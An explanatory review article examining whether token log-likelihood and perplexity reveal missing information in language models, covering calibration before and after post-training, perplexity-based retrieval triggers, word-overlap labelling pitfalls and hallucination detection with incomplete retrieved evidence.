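# Does token log-likelihood show when a language model lacks information?

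## What does the log-likelihood of an answer measure?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, with well over a hundred thousand entries in modern systems (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024, *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*). At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, given all the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

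The model computes these probabilities anyway, and they seem like a natural measure of confidence. If a model gave its answer a low probability, it may have lacked a fact it needed. That fact may be missing from the text the user supplied, such as a contract or search results, or from the model's internal knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone. Engineers already rely on this inference. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a system that looks up documents while the model is writing. It starts a search when it predicts that the model's uncertainty over the coming tokens will pass a set threshold. Whether such inferences hold depends on what the probabilities measure.

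### From one token to a whole answer

Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), a set of lecture slides, starts from the probability of the next token given a prefix and uses the chain rule of probability to get from there to a whole sequence. With x for the prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the T tokens of an answer, the probability of the answer is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

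Here y_{<t} stands for the answer tokens before position t. The logarithm of this product is the log-likelihood of the answer. Researchers usually flip its sign and work with the loss, or negative log-likelihood. The loss of one token is

$$\ell_t = -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, the loss of an answer is the sum of its token losses.

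That sum has an awkward property. No token has a negative loss, so each further token can only push the total up, and short answers automatically look less uncertain than long ones, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out. The common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the average loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{\bar{\ell}}$$

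Perplexity ranks answers in the same order as average loss and is easier to picture. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets as the model behaving as if it were choosing evenly among about seven tokens at each step.

Dividing the loss by the answer's length can reverse a ranking. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a higher total loss than an answer of two tokens, each with probability 0.5 (2.11 against 1.39), but a lower average loss (0.11 against 0.69). Averaging also reduces the effect of one doubtful token when the answer has many easy ones. Researchers disagree about which measure to use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised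 ones for long answers, where the raw product becomes very small. Aichberger and colleagues argue for the undivided loss of the most probable answer and regard length normalisation as a heuristic that makes the estimate worse.

The sum should include only the answer's tokens. Unusual names or odd formatting in the prompt would raise perplexity whatever the model wrote afterwards, so *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) leaves the prompt out of its calculation.

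### The model's own answer and the correct answer

The formulas work for any string of tokens, and researchers apply them to two different strings. One is the response that the model generated. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements in a model's output), computes the average loss of this response and treats a higher value as a higher risk of hallucination. This own-answer loss needs no answer key, so anyone who can see the token probabilities can compute it while a system is running.

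*LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models learn from their training data, instead appends the known correct answer to the question and measures the probability the model gives each answer token. This technique, in which the model doesn't generate an answer, is called teacher forcing. *LUMOS* reports the length-normalised probability, which is 1 divided by the perplexity. The reference-answer loss is the average loss on a known correct answer, so computing it requires an answer key. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) also refers to the correct answer when it defines perplexity as a model's surprise at ground-truth data. Readers who see "perplexity" in a paper therefore have to check whether it was computed on the correct answer or on the model's own.

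An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A contract sets a notice period of 10 days, and a user asks a model how long the notice period is. For simplicity, the answer is a single token and the model decodes greedily. The prompt includes the clause in one of three cases and omits it in the other two.

| Situation | Model's answer | Probability of its answer | Probability of "10" | Own-answer loss | Reference-answer loss |
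|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in view | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Clause missing, hesitant model | 30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Clause missing, model with a strong default | 30 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.61 |

When the clause is removed, both losses rise for the hesitant model, so either would show the problem. The model with a strong default instead gives high probability to a wrong answer. Its own-answer loss is 0.05, almost the same as the 0.03 for the model given the clause. Only the reference-answer loss shows the mistake, and computing it requires already knowing that the answer is 10.

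The reference-answer loss has weaknesses too. It mixes correctness with confidence, as Veličković and colleagues show for a simplified case with two possible answers. If a model always gives its favoured answer the probability c and is right in a share a of cases, its average reference-answer loss is

$$-a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time at a constant confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.93. A model that is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61 and looks better, because the logarithm heavily penalizes each of the first model's confident errors. The reference-answer loss also depends on how the reference answer is worded. A model that would have written "ten" can give a low probability to "10" even though it has the information.

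### Concentration and its causes

With greedy decoding, the own-answer loss of a one-token answer is minus the logarithm of the largest probability in the distribution. A loss of 0.05 means that all other tokens together hold 5% of the probability, and a loss of 1.61 means that they hold 80%. For sampled answers, the average total loss equals the distribution's entropy, the standard measure of how spread out it is. Aichberger and colleagues note that the total loss of the most probable answer is a lower bound on that entropy. In both cases, the loss is calculated from the model's distribution alone and measures how concentrated it is. The contract and the correct answer affect the loss only through their effect on that distribution.

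The concentration of a model's probability distribution is evidence about missing information only if the distribution flattens when the fact is missing and nothing else flattens it.

The first condition often holds. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), which deals with questions about a supplied text, notes that a model's output distribution tends to become more uniform when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, and further information can reduce it. It shows up in the output distribution only when the model has no strong alternative answer, and in the third row of the table the model has one.

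The second condition fails whenever a question has more than one good continuation. Variability that comes from the task rather than from the model's knowledge is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the pure case of a fair coin, which no context or training data would let a model predict with better than 50% accuracy. Ordinary questions can have a milder form of this uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. If N answers are equally good and the model spreads its probability evenly among them, each has a probability of 1/N and a loss of ln N. With eight suitable animals, the loss is 2.08, well above the 1.61 of the hesitant model in the contract example, even though this model isn't missing any information.

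Wording has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a model is given the notice clause and splits its probability evenly between "10" and "ten", its loss is 0.69, and none of that comes from uncertainty about the contract. Some methods largely remove this problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread, but a loss computed on one string of tokens cannot be corrected this way.

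*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions from missing knowledge because the remedies differ. An ambiguous question, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" when no championship is named, calls for a request for clarification. A knowledge gap calls for hedging, a search tool or a better model. Goloburda and colleagues found that models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it with apparent confidence, rather than spreading probability across the possible readings. As a result, uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for wrong answers to clear questions.

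They tested this with 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and an ambiguous one missing a key detail, which nobody could answer without asking for clarification. They discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is random discarding and 1 is ideal. Averaged over five models, the perplexity of the answer scored 0.556 on the single-answer questions, 0.372 on the questions with several acceptable answers, and 0.415 on the single-answer and ambiguous questions combined. All sixteen methods compared also scored lower on the latter two sets, so the weakness is not specific to perplexity. Because the questions came without documents, the results concern only gaps in internal knowledge.

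### Absent from the text or absent from the model

A fact can be missing from the supplied text, from internal knowledge, or from both. The ten-day clause appears only in one private contract, so removing it from the prompt leaves the model without the fact in either place. Internal knowledge can then provide only a typical period, such as thirty days if that was usual in the contracts the model trained on.

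Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, describe a case in which internal knowledge steps in more successfully. An American travel guide contains the sentence "Drive on the right", and a user asks which side of the road cars drive on. A program then shortens the guide to save space and drops the sentence. One reader model, as they call a model that answers from a supplied text, still answers "the right" because that is its default. A second reader model, given the same compressed context, falls back on a different default and answers "the left". The first answer is correct and yet has no support in the text. Nothing obliges its loss to rise, since the model would have written the same words without the guide. (Tests of compressed contexts often track the answer-likelihood drop, which is the average log-probability of a fixed answer under the full text minus its value under the shortened one.)

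The meaning of the loss therefore depends partly on the supplied text. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) argues that low perplexity supports an answer only when the retrieved evidence constrains what the model can plausibly write. When the prompt contains good evidence, the model gives an unsupported claim a lower probability, so the claim's loss rises. When the evidence is poor, the model can complete the answer from internal knowledge and give an unsupported claim high probability. The same low perplexity can come from a model that read the fact in the prompt, one that learned it in training, or one that learned only what such answers usually look like.

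### Two ways to test the score

An evaluator can test whether the loss ranks wrong answers above correct ones, or whether the probabilities behind it are calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher loss than a random correct one. Suppose two wrong answers have losses of 1.61 and 0.05, and three correct answers have losses of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.70. The wrong answer at 1.61 has a higher loss than all three correct ones, and the wrong answer at 0.05 has a higher loss than only one. The loss therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 0.67. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. If both wrong answers were confident errors with a loss of 0.05, only two pairs would be ordered correctly and the AUROC would be 0.33. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a higher loss points towards correct answers.

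The result also depends on what counts as a bad answer. Aichberger and colleagues count wrong answers, while Ansari and Agrahari count answers that the retrieved text does not support. The answer "the right" from the shortened travel guide is correct but unsupported, so only Ansari and Agrahari would count it as bad. Their definition is the relevant one for a question about missing context.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so about ninety of every hundred answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. A score can rank every correct answer above every wrong one without being calibrated. If every correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5, the AUROC is 1, even though all the answers at 0.6 are right and none of those at 0.5 are. Ansari and Agrahari therefore report ranking and calibration separately. When they combined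 perplexity with other features, the combined score separated supported from unsupported answers about as well as perplexity alone, but the average calibration error fell from 0.072 to 0.035.

Good calibration does not reveal a missing clause either. If ninety-five of a hundred contracts have a notice period of thirty days, a model that sees none of the clauses and answers "30" every time with probability 0.95 is perfectly calibrated. All hundred answers have the same loss, 0.05, so the loss cannot distinguish the five wrong answers from the rest, and the AUROC is 0.5.

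## How well does a high loss reveal that a model does not know the answer?

Questions with no accompanying text are the simplest test of the loss, because the model can answer them only from internal knowledge. A model that lacks the fact has to guess, and its guess should have a lower probability than an answer it learned well.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best evidence for high loss as a sign that a model doesn't know the answer comes from base models, which are trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text (pretraining). Developers then turn a base model into a chat assistant through post-training, usually with example conversations (instruction tuning) and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people prefer.

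*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that base models are typically calibrated on the next token. The answer to a multiple-choice or true/false question is a single token, so its probability is often calibrated too. The paper cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), among others, for this result.

Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. In the two-answer formula from the previous section, lowering that probability to 0.6 cuts the average reference-answer loss from 0.70 to 0.67. Pretraining minimises this same loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with a given answer.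 That is plausible for a one-word reply but much less so when the answer comes from a long chain of reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on open-ended questions from four datasets, using models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated in any style of reply. Because this confidence comes from many samples, the result is only indirect evidence that a high average loss on a single answer reveals that the model does not know.

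OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) documented worse calibration after instruction tuning, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). More recently, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They read the probabilities of the four answer letters directly from each model and sorted them into ten bins. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by bin size, between the mean probability in a bin and the share of its options that are correct.

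| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

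After post-training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of that increase (0.13) remained when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted the post-trained models in the same plain format as the base models, and the chat format added the rest. The larger post-trained model in each family had a smaller calibration error than the smaller one.

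Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give two explanations from earlier research. The reward models that guide RLHF often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct, and training on human preferences can concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of alternatives that might be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. All three pressures can lower the own-answer loss without adding knowledge.

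Post-training may also make a single measurement less stable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions and found the chat version more sensitive to the wording.

A poorly calibrated model can still give wrong answers a higher loss than correct ones. Suppose a base model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.4, and post-training raises these to 0.98 and 0.90. The wrong answer still has the higher loss, so the AUROC is unchanged. But its loss has fallen from 0.92 to 0.11, so a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags it. Engineers therefore have to reset any threshold for each model.

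Engineers can also correct the probabilities after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and they fit the constant on questions with known answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses this method as one of its baselines on four open models whose calibration was notably poor after preference training. Since all the scores for a token are divided by the same number, the most likely choice stays the same. The method can lower the probability assigned to a wrong answer, but it doesn't supply the missing fact.

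### Using the loss to decide when to search

A system that can look things up needs to know when to do so. Searching for every question costs time and money, and irrelevant passages can mislead the model. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses the average own-answer loss to make the decision:

1. The model answers the question without any documents.
2. The system averages the loss over the tokens of this answer.
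3. It compares the average with a threshold chosen in advance.
4. If the loss is at or below the threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise it searches, adds what it finds to the prompt and has the model answer again.

With a threshold of 0.5, an answer with an average loss of 0.2 would go straight to the user, and one with a loss of 1.1 would start a search. *Decide Then Retrieve* varied the threshold on two question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. As the threshold rose, more questions skipped the search and the accuracy of the answers given without a search fell steadily, so high-loss answers were wrong more often. The model has no documents at this stage, so a low loss is evidence only about its internal knowledge.

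Other systems apply the same idea to parts of an answer. FLARE (2023) searches when a token's probability falls below a threshold and then regenerates the text. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) computes the average loss of each intermediate conclusion that a searching agent reaches.

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such triggers, testing 27 uncertainty scores and eight purpose-built retrieval systems. They ran the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly ask for a single fact, while 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require the model to combine several. For each score, they trained simple classifiers to decide whether to search and reported the best one. They counted an answer as correct if it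 contained the reference answer. The results for perplexity were as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy, never searching | Accuracy, always searching | Accuracy, perplexity trigger | Searches per question, perplexity trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.77 |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.316 | 0.98 |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.646 | 0.16 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.96 |
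| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 1.00 |
| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

The perplexity trigger worked best on TriviaQA, where it skipped 84% of the searches and still scored 0.036 higher than constant searching. On Natural Questions it skipped about a quarter of the searches without losing accuracy. On the other four datasets it searched almost every time. The model answered 28.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without searching, so a perfect trigger could have skipped at least those searches, but the perplexity trigger skipped almost none. The standard deviation of these accuracies is about 0.02 (0.01 on MuSiQue), and only the TriviaQA gain over constant searching exceeds it.

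Perplexity's rank among the 27 scores depends heavily on the classifier. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ranked the scores by accuracy on each dataset and averaged the ranks. Perplexity tied for eighth when they used the best classifier for each score, but came twentieth when they averaged results over all the classifiers. Mean probability, another score based on token probabilities, came second and first in those rankings, respectively. Most of the differences in accuracy are smaller than the standard deviation, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which score is best.

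They also measured how well the scores separate questions the model can answer alone from those it can't. Mean entropy, which is closely related to perplexity and averages the spread of each token's distribution, had an AUROC between 0.62 on Natural Questions and 0.74 on SQuAD. That is clearly better than chance, but any threshold misclassifies many questions. Classifiers trained on one dataset and used on another often became worse at identifying what the model knew and tended to trigger more searches.

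*Know Before You Fetch* (2026) concludes from the comparison that simple uncertainty estimates often match complex systems in answer quality and are more efficient. That is a fair summary for single-fact questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, however, the DRAGIN system scored 0.456 by searching 2.9 times per question, while the perplexity trigger scored 0.376. The simple triggers searched at most once, which is often too little when the second fact to look up depends on the first.

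On MuSiQue, the model could answer few questions without searching. The trigger correctly started searches, but accuracy didn't improve because they rarely found the information needed. A high loss can therefore show that a fact is missing without showing that a search will find it. Zhang and Pei add that token entropy mixes missing knowledge with inherent randomness, which also makes it hard to tell when a search would help.

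*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) therefore tries to predict whether a search will help. It deals with reasoning models, which write 12,000 to 25,000 tokens before they answer, so sampling several complete answers to measure their spread would take too much computation. Instead, it scores each reasoning step by combining three signals, with weights based on data about whether retrieval helped. One of the signals depends on how clearly the document collection identifies the names mentioned in that step. On MuSiQue, the system reached an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question. IRCoT, an older method that searches repeatedly as the model reasons, reached 65.4% with 3.4 searches.

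### Word-overlap labels and answer length

The reliability of an AUROC depends on the labels that mark answers right or wrong. Many studies produce these labels with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest series of words that it and the reference share in the same order. The score falls when the answer contains many other words, and by convention an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as wrong.

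In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) replaced these labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgments of whether each answer was factually correct. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and used perplexity to rank the answers. To check the labels, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini both caught 96% of the errors, but the people agreed with only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L marked as wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

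The change of labels had very different effects on the two models:

| Model and dataset | AUROC of perplexity, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC of perplexity, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.703 | 0.687 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.627 |

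The paper reports a fall of "up to 45.9%", which is the drop from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on Natural Questions. Janiak and colleagues divide the difference by the lower figure; dividing by the original figure gives 31%. Perplexity had looked like a strong detector in this case but turned out to be only slightly better than chance. For Llama, its score barely changed on two of the datasets, and on TriviaQA it did better with the model judge's labels. The loss therefore carries information about what Llama knows, but this result may not hold for other models.

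Answer length can make a detector look more accurate than it is when the correctness labels also depend on length. If the reference answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris" has a ROUGE-L score of 1. The reply "The capital of France is Paris" is also correct, but it scores 0.29 because only one of its six words matches, so it is labelled wrong. Any detector whose score rises with length will flag the second reply, and the evaluation will count that as a correctly detected error. Janiak and colleagues showed this by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. The facts stayed the same, but four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

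There is also a real link between length and error. When the model was asked for concise answers, its wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its correct ones. When the model judge supplied the labels and the prompt included example answers, answer length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral, higher than perplexity's 0.635. For Llama, perplexity had the higher average, 0.784 against 0.671, so it can't be just a proxy for length there.

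Answer length is an unreliable sign of missing knowledge, however. When the prompt asked for long answers, correct and wrong answers became almost exactly the same length, and accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%. Vaguely reworded questions also led to longer answers, so length can increase for reasons other than missing knowledge.

The length effect doesn't fully explain the drop in Mistral's score. Perplexity rose strongly with length for Llama (a correlation of 0.84) but fell with length for Mistral (−0.42). Labels that penalise long answers should therefore have inflated perplexity's score for Llama and lowered it for Mistral, but the measured inflation was in Mistral's score. Length can distort these evaluations, as the repetition test shows, but something else must also have raised Mistral's score to 0.852.

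### Adding the runner-up answers

The loss of one answer doesn't depend on how the model distributes the rest of the probability. If a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether one other answer has 0.4 or the rest is spread over hundreds of unlikely strings. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) tries to improve on this with PRO, a score that is still based on sequence likelihood but also takes the other likely answers into account.

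The method generates ten candidate answers and discards those with a probability below a threshold α. If K answers remain, with probabilities p₁ ≥ … ≥ p_K, the score is

$$\mathrm{PRO} = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

This is a lower bound on the entropy of all possible answers, provided the search has found the K most probable ones. Every answer outside the top K then has a probability of at most p_K, and so a total loss of at least −ln p_K. The formula uses that minimum for all of them. When only one answer passes the threshold, PRO equals that answer's total loss. With the threshold α at 0.3, the model with a rival answer at 0.4 has a PRO score of 0.80, while the model with scattered alternatives stays at 0.69.

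Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families on TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and Natural Questions. PRO had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, including two ties with total loss. Its average AUROC was 0.739, against 0.715 for total loss, 0.646 for average loss and 0.618 for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures the spread over the groups. PRO doesn't group answers by meaning, so differences in wording can still raise it.

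The improvement over total loss is modest and partly depends on tuning. The researchers chose α separately for each model and dataset, using about 100 questions with known answers, and the values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. They suggest 0.4 when no such questions are available.

A more serious weakness is that the labels come from ROUGE-L with the 0.3 cut-off, the same kind that Janiak and colleagues found unreliable. These labels penalise long answers, and total loss grows with length, so they may favour total loss and PRO over average loss. One of the paper's own checks is consistent with this. For Gemma 7B on SciQ, average loss beat total loss by 0.751 to 0.726 with a lenient cut-off of 0.1, but total loss was slightly ahead, by 0.823 to 0.818, with a strict cut-off of 0.5, which fails more of the long answers. PRO led at every cut-off, but by only 0.006 over average loss at the most lenient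 one.

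## Does the signal survive when the supplied evidence is incomplete?

Many systems give the model documents so that it doesn't have to rely on internal knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called a retriever finds the few passages in a collection that best match the question, and the system adds them to the prompt. These passages can be on the right subject but still lack the fact needed to answer the question.

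Search systems sometimes return misleading passages, which point to a wrong answer. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the ten highest-ranked passages for each of about 5,000 questions from five datasets. Depending on the search system, 20% to 35% of the passages were misleading. Adding a reranker, which re-sorts the search results, raised that share.

### Altered answers with the evidence in view

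Ansari and Agrahari tested whether perplexity can identify answers that the retrieved passages don't support. They used four instruction-tuned models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on HotpotQA and SQuAD. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they collected faithful answers and altered ones. To get an altered answer, they prompted the model to make one small unsupported change, such as a different date, a plausible detail that the passages lack, or a false link between two retrieved facts. They kept the altered answer only if a judge model also classified it as unsupported by the passages.

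They then matched faithful and altered answers by word count, so that length couldn't identify the altered ones. Length alone then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53, while perplexity reached 0.81 to 0.91. In all eight combinations, perplexity also beat the best of three detectors that don't use the model's uncertainty (0.68 to 0.84). At a threshold strict enough that at least 95% of the flagged answers were unsupported, perplexity flagged a median of 37% of the unsupported answers.

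In the contract example, the loss works well when the prompt includes the notice clause. "30" then has a probability of 0.01, so changing the answer to it gives a loss of 4.61. Without the clause, the model with a strong default gives the same answer a loss of only 0.05. The answer is unsupported in both cases, but its loss is high only when the context makes it improbable.

The test is easier than real use, however, because a model's own answer consists of words that it found likely, whereas an altered answer contains a detail that the model added on instruction. Ansari and Agrahari computed the perplexity from only the question and the passages, so the instruction could not make the added detail look more likely. The high AUROCs show that the loss can detect a planted error when the model has good evidence, but we can infer less from them about errors that a model makes without being told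 to.

### Natural answers from a single passage

For the harder test, Ansari and Agrahari gave the models only the top-ranked passage and let them answer without any editing. This is a severe restriction for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Judge models then labelled each answer as supported or unsupported by the passage. In two of the five combinations tested this way, the ranking reversed. Further runs with two to four passages gave much better results for the same two combinations:

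| Model and dataset | Passages | Unsupported answers out of 100 | AUROC of perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 | 0.180–0.400 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 | 0.644–0.852 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 0.825 | 0.724–0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 | 0.069–0.398 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 | 0.658–0.847 |
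| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 0.827 | 0.741–0.905 |

An AUROC of 0.200 means that when a supported answer is paired with an unsupported one, the unsupported answer has the lower loss about 80% of the time. A system that rechecked the highest-loss answers first would therefore have tended to recheck Qwen's few supported answers before most of the unsupported ones.

Ansari and Agrahari found two recurring patterns when they read the answers. Some models used internal knowledge to write a plausible answer that the passage didn't support. Others declined to answer but repeated names from the question that didn't appear in the passage. Both kinds of answer can consist entirely of probable words. Across five random samples, combinations with more unsupported answers tended to have lower AUROCs (rank correlation −0.81).

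The second passage didn't bring every combination of model and dataset to the same level. Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 with two, three or four passages. Ansari and Agrahari warn that extra passages can distract the model, so they don't recommend simply retrieving more.

### How strong is the evidence for a reversal?

The lowest AUROC, Qwen's on SQuAD, depends on only seven supported answers out of a hundred. Each accounts for a seventh of the pairs, so one unusual answer could move the AUROC by up to 0.14. The interval lies entirely below 0.5, but it comes from resampling the same seven answers, so it can't account for how other supported answers might differ. Gemma's result is firmer because it includes 29 supported answers.

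The recovery with a second passage is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the one-passage answers came from a separate run. Qwen gave 93 unsupported answers with one passage and 43 with two. That is a large drop for one extra passage, and other differences between the runs may have contributed.

Two judge models agreed on 99.8% of the labels for the one-passage answers, which shows that they applied the criterion consistently but not that people would have agreed with them. The main concern is how they labeled refusals. Suppose a user asks who founded a company and the model replies that the passage doesn't say. That answer is honest, but a strict judge could label it unsupported because the passage never mentions the company. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to decline unanswerable questions do so with low entropy, as they do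 when they give confident correct answers. If many of Qwen's 93 unsupported answers were refusals, the reversal partly reflects honest refusals given with high confidence. Ansari and Agrahari don't report how many were refusals.

The results are less dramatic with human labels. RAGTruth is a collection of retrieval-based answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Ansari and Agrahari had their four models score 875 of its answers to questions, all written by other models. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.584, ranging from 0.515 for Gemma to 0.615 for Qwen. Combining perplexity with other token-probability measures and the distance in meaning between answer and passages raised the AUROC to 0.643.

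*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) used parts of the same collection with Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.64 for Mistral on questions but 0.46 to 0.52 in the other five settings, which included summaries, so it is usually close to chance on human-labelled answers. The reversal in the one-passage test may be specific to a few models and datasets, but the high scores on altered answers were not repeated on natural ones.

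Kuleshova and colleagues suggest why good evidence doesn't always produce a low loss. Induction heads, the parts of a model that copy patterns from earlier text, help it reproduce facts from a passage. When the researchers disabled the five strongest heads, correct answers became less probable. But the same heads appear to activate "entropy neurons", which flatten the output distribution. An answer copied faithfully from a passage can therefore look uncertain and be wrongly flagged. Their method reduces the entropy score when the induction heads are active, and it matched or beat the strongest alternatives in most settings.

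*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) provides evidence for the signal, reporting a correlation of 0.85 between token entropy and hallucination over 2,000 retrieval-based answers. When entropy was below 0.6, judges found 94% of the answers grounded, and when it was above 1.8, 72% were hallucinated. All the answers come from one dataset, Relational-QA, so the result shows only that the signal can be strong in some settings. The researchers traced 67 of 100 high-entropy failures to a top passage that was related to the question but factually contradictory. They inspected only high-entropy failures, so they couldn't tell how often such a passage leads to a confident error.

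### Irrelevant and misleading passages

An irrelevant passage can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) estimated the entropy of Llama 2's answers to questions from the PopQA dataset by sampling ten answers to each. The average entropy was 1.29 without a document and 0.34 with a relevant one. With an irrelevant document it was 1.11, significantly lower than with none, although such documents didn't improve accuracy.

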